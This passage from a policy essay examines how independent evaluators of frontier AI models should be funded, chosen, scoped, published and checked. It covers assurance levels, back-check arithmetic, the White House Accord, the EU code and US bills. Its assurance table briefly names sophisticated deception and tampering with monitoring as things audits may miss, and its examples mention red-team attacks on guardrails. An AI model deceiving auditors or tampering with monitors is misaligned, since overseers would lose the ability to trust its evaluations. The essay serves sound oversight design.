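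A lottery among qualified evaluators would leave the fund the least room for favouritism. But it could assign a biosecurity specialist to test a model's hacking skills, so the fund would need a separate list for each kind of work, and each list would need more than one or two names.

If the developer still chooses its evaluator, rotation is probably the easiest substitute. When a contract runs for three years and the developer can neither renew it nor end it early, the evaluator has no renewal to lose. The contract should also bar the developer from giving the evaluator other work for some time afterwards. But each new evaluator needs time to learn the developer's systems, and leading developers release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Changing evaluators with each model would leave little time for evaluation.

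Insurers have paid for inspections before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

But an insurer has a financial interest in strict evaluation only up to the limit of its policy. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a billion-dollar one, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would only keep the first from becoming the second. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says insurance will probably work better for ordinary failures of AI in use than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. The paper doesn't recommend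 any one source of payment, because there is so little evidence comparing them, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 away from having companies pay for their own audits.

### What else the evaluator may sell

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what accountants may sell to audit clients. Evaluators would describe a fault and the evidence that would show it was fixed. Someone else would make the repair, and they would have to learn the system too.

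The ban leaves a gap for vendors. A guardrail firm could test a developer's model without selling the developer anything, then sell protection to the businesses that use the model. A harsh report would help those sales. To close the gap, the rule would have to cover any product whose sales depend on what the report finds, whoever buys it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors avoid relying on one client. In other kinds of auditing, the usual warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI evaluators would struggle to stay below that. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and divided its work evenly among them, would still get 16.7% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher limit. Paying evaluators from a common fund would end their dependence on any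 one client for fees, but they would then depend on the fund.

Under the paper's rule, lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members may if they disclose them. Many experts hold such shares, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell them at short notice. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that excludes anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company or whose immediate family does. The stricter rule seems better for everyone who helps judge the results, because a person can influence a report without leading the team. The looser rule is easier to defend for a specialist with one narrow task.

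Cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors involve a similar trade-off. A long period could exclude many of the people who know how these systems work, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests hiring developers' recent employees as subcontractors for specific technical work. That doesn't help with auditors who hope to join the developer later. Evaluators would probably have to pay more to attract staff who accept limits on where they can work next.

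### Who sets the scope

Kalkar and colleagues divide this decision among several bodies. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need outside evaluation. Before testing began, the evaluator would record a plan naming the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The licensing body would judge whether the evaluator's requests were proportionate. A developer that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could run tests beyond the plan but would have to report those results separately.

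Recording the plan beforehand keeps the lab and the vendor from changing what the evaluation measures after they see the results. Quillgate, the invented vendor that tried three sets of attacks and put the highest leak rate in its headline, would have had to choose one set in advance or report all three.

Evaluators need the means to carry out their plans. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in international joint tests. They distinguished control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. Evaluators that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still,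 it suggests that evaluators relying on a developer's free computing time would benefit from a contract that guarantees them a set amount, which the developer can't withdraw during the work.

The depth of an evaluation also limits what its report can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
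|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months of testing, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
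| 3, high | Several years of access to all models and major decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, designed to catch active deception | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and the last two dates assume large investments soon. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks closer to level 1 than level 2, judging by its length and access.

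From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company has to fund the audit. A developer that pays its own auditor therefore can't get past level 2, however much access it gives.

### Who may publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Kalkar and colleagues would instead require a public statement for every evaluation, giving what it covered, the overall result and its limits. The full report would go to the company and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court if the company had something to correct. A business using the model would learn how the model performed in that business's setting, without seeing the developer's secrets.

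A compulsory public statement is better protection than an optional summary, because a company can choose not to publish the summary. But companies can use a short public result as a badge in advertisements, and buyers may not read the limits printed beside it.

Developers can also influence a report by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators give "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company couldn't pass by keeping quiet. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This puts more pressure on the company, but somebody neutral must decide which reasons are good. Under both proposals, the company could reply to the findings and have its objections recorded.

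### Who checks the checker

Suppose a lenient report would bring an evaluator $2 million in repeat business, and getting caught would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost clients. At a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected loss equals the gain, so the chance has to be higher than that to deter an evaluator that cares only about money.

A back-check won't expose every false pass. If it finds half of them, the chance of getting caught is half the share of reports that receive one, so over 40% of reports need a back-check. The general formula is

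share of reports to check = gain from leniency / (cost of getting caught × share of false passes that a back-check finds)

Changing one number at a time shows what helps.

| Case | Gain from leniency | Cost of getting caught | False passes found | Reports to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 million | $10 million | 50% | Over 40% |
| Better back-checks | $2 million | $10 million | 80% | Over 25% |
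| Double the penalty | $2 million | $20 million | 50% | Over 20% |
| Little repeat business to win | $0.5 million | $10 million | 50% | Over 10% |
| Very weak back-checks | $2 million | $10 million | 10% | Even 100% is too few |

Random assignment and contracts that the developer can't renew both take away most of the evaluator's repeat business, which reduces the need for checks more than doubling the penalty does. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated 20% of the readings. Checking the same share of reports in the example would be enough only if the evaluator gained less than $1 million from leniency.

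The $10 million penalty may be unrealistic for a small evaluator. An evaluator with only $3 million to lose would be deterred only if its chance of getting caught were above 67%, and back-checking every report would give only a 50% chance. Losing its licence, and with it years of future work, may be the largest penalty available.

Back-checks can also be wrong. If they mistakenly contradict 5% of honest passes, checking 40% of reports gives an honest evaluator a 2% chance of losing $10 million, an average loss of $200,000 per report. That makes honesty less profitable, so the share of reports that need checking rises to about 44%. A second opinion before any penalty would help. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to evaluators who had no part in the original work, paid for from a reserve that neither the companies nor the first evaluator could block.

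Repeating 40% of level 2 audits in full would add at least $400,000 to their average cost. Repeating only the tests that mattered most to the conclusion would cost much less and might still expose most deliberate false passes. It would do less to catch an evaluator who asked the wrong questions in good faith.

Both papers propose a permanent body, modelled on the PCAOB, to inspect evaluators' work. In the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, this body would examine some evaluations at random, and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would be barred from new work and could lose its licence. The paper also suggests slipping test cases into evaluators' normal work without telling them, an idea from forensic science.

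### The Accord, the EU code and Anthropic's draft bill

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the Accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

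The companies agreed in December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

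Measured against the six choices, the Accord does little more than require an auditor. The company hires the auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from tighter qualifications. The criticism is still sound, and Mascellino's account of the Accord doesn't contradict it. Some of Desai's remedies, such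 as disclosing commercial relationships before the work starts and accepting outside review of its quality, would also restrict firms like Schellman.

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal handled a similar conflict well in *Verifying The Stack* (2026), which proposes a formal role for third-party overseers. It tells readers to weigh the analysis in light of its authors' interest. It also leaves accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules open, saying its authors should have no "privileged voice" on them.

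The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more than the Accord. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act, so companies have a legal reason to sign. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

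The requirement applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. That is reasonable when so few exist, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to search hard. A regulator could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping a public list of available, qualified evaluators.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require less of evaluators than the main competing proposals in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have the government's testing centre, CAISI, license them. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, would license them through the Department of Commerce and require an assessment every six months.

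Doing without a licence would let new evaluators start work at once. But the government would then have no licence to revoke, so the bill would need another way to punish a false pass. Kalkar and colleagues add that the government could act on an evaluation only if the evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that found a serious fault below that threshold would have to rely on the developer or public pressure to get it fixed.

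Licensing alone wouldn't make the House draft strict, because the draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which weakens the penalty for getting caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a case for narrower protection, because without it a developer could silence a small auditor by threatening to sue. Protecting evaluators from suits by the companies they criticise, but not from suits by people harmed by a system they carelessly passed, would better preserve criticism and deter careless work.

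Illinois's SB 315, whose audits start in 2028, requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier developers, and somebody will have to decide whether that rules out a firm that depends on developers' fees. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which companies that pass verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That encourages companies to take part, but it also gives them more reason to want lenient verification.

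### Objections to stricter rules

The most practical objection is the shortage of qualified people. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluators and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had over 100 technical staff. Bans on shareholders and recent employees would reduce the supply further.

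The shortage is a good reason to introduce those bans gradually, but a weaker reason to let developers choose their evaluators, because a fund can assign the same few evaluators that developers would otherwise hire. The paper suggests training academics and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a small firm needn't master everything.

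Developers also worry about their secrets, particularly if the same evaluator works for their rivals. Other industries manage this with "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give somebody an advantage. Evaluators can also work at the developer's premises on monitored computers, and face penalties for leaks. Researchers have tested software that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but so far only on small, non-commercial models. All of these methods restrict who sees the evidence, which gives a developer no reason to suppress the evaluator's conclusion.

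A public body that assigns evaluators could use its power to favour one company or punish another. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to put the licensing body outside government, as America does with the accreditation of engineering degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would reserve a significant share of seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. Assigning evaluators by lottery would also help, although whoever decides which evaluators enter the lottery would still have considerable power. A government can also steer a fund by neglecting it, for instance by never filling its vacancies.

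Cost is the strongest objection from small firms. A level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would take 6% to 12% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but about 0.1% for a developer that earns $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that some start-ups might abandon a product because of the cost, which would benefit their larger competitors. Sliding fees would help, as would limiting the requirement to dangerous uses. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model might need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts e-mails.

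A small buyer can get much of the protection through an ordinary contract. The bank with the chatbot can have an outside tester plant 300 attacks, give the guardrail's vendor two weeks to correct factual errors but no power over the conclusion, and then have somebody else repeat a random 60 of the attacks. If the tester invented 30 of the 300 results, and repeating an attack always exposes an invented result, the chance that the 60 include none of them is less than one in a thousand.
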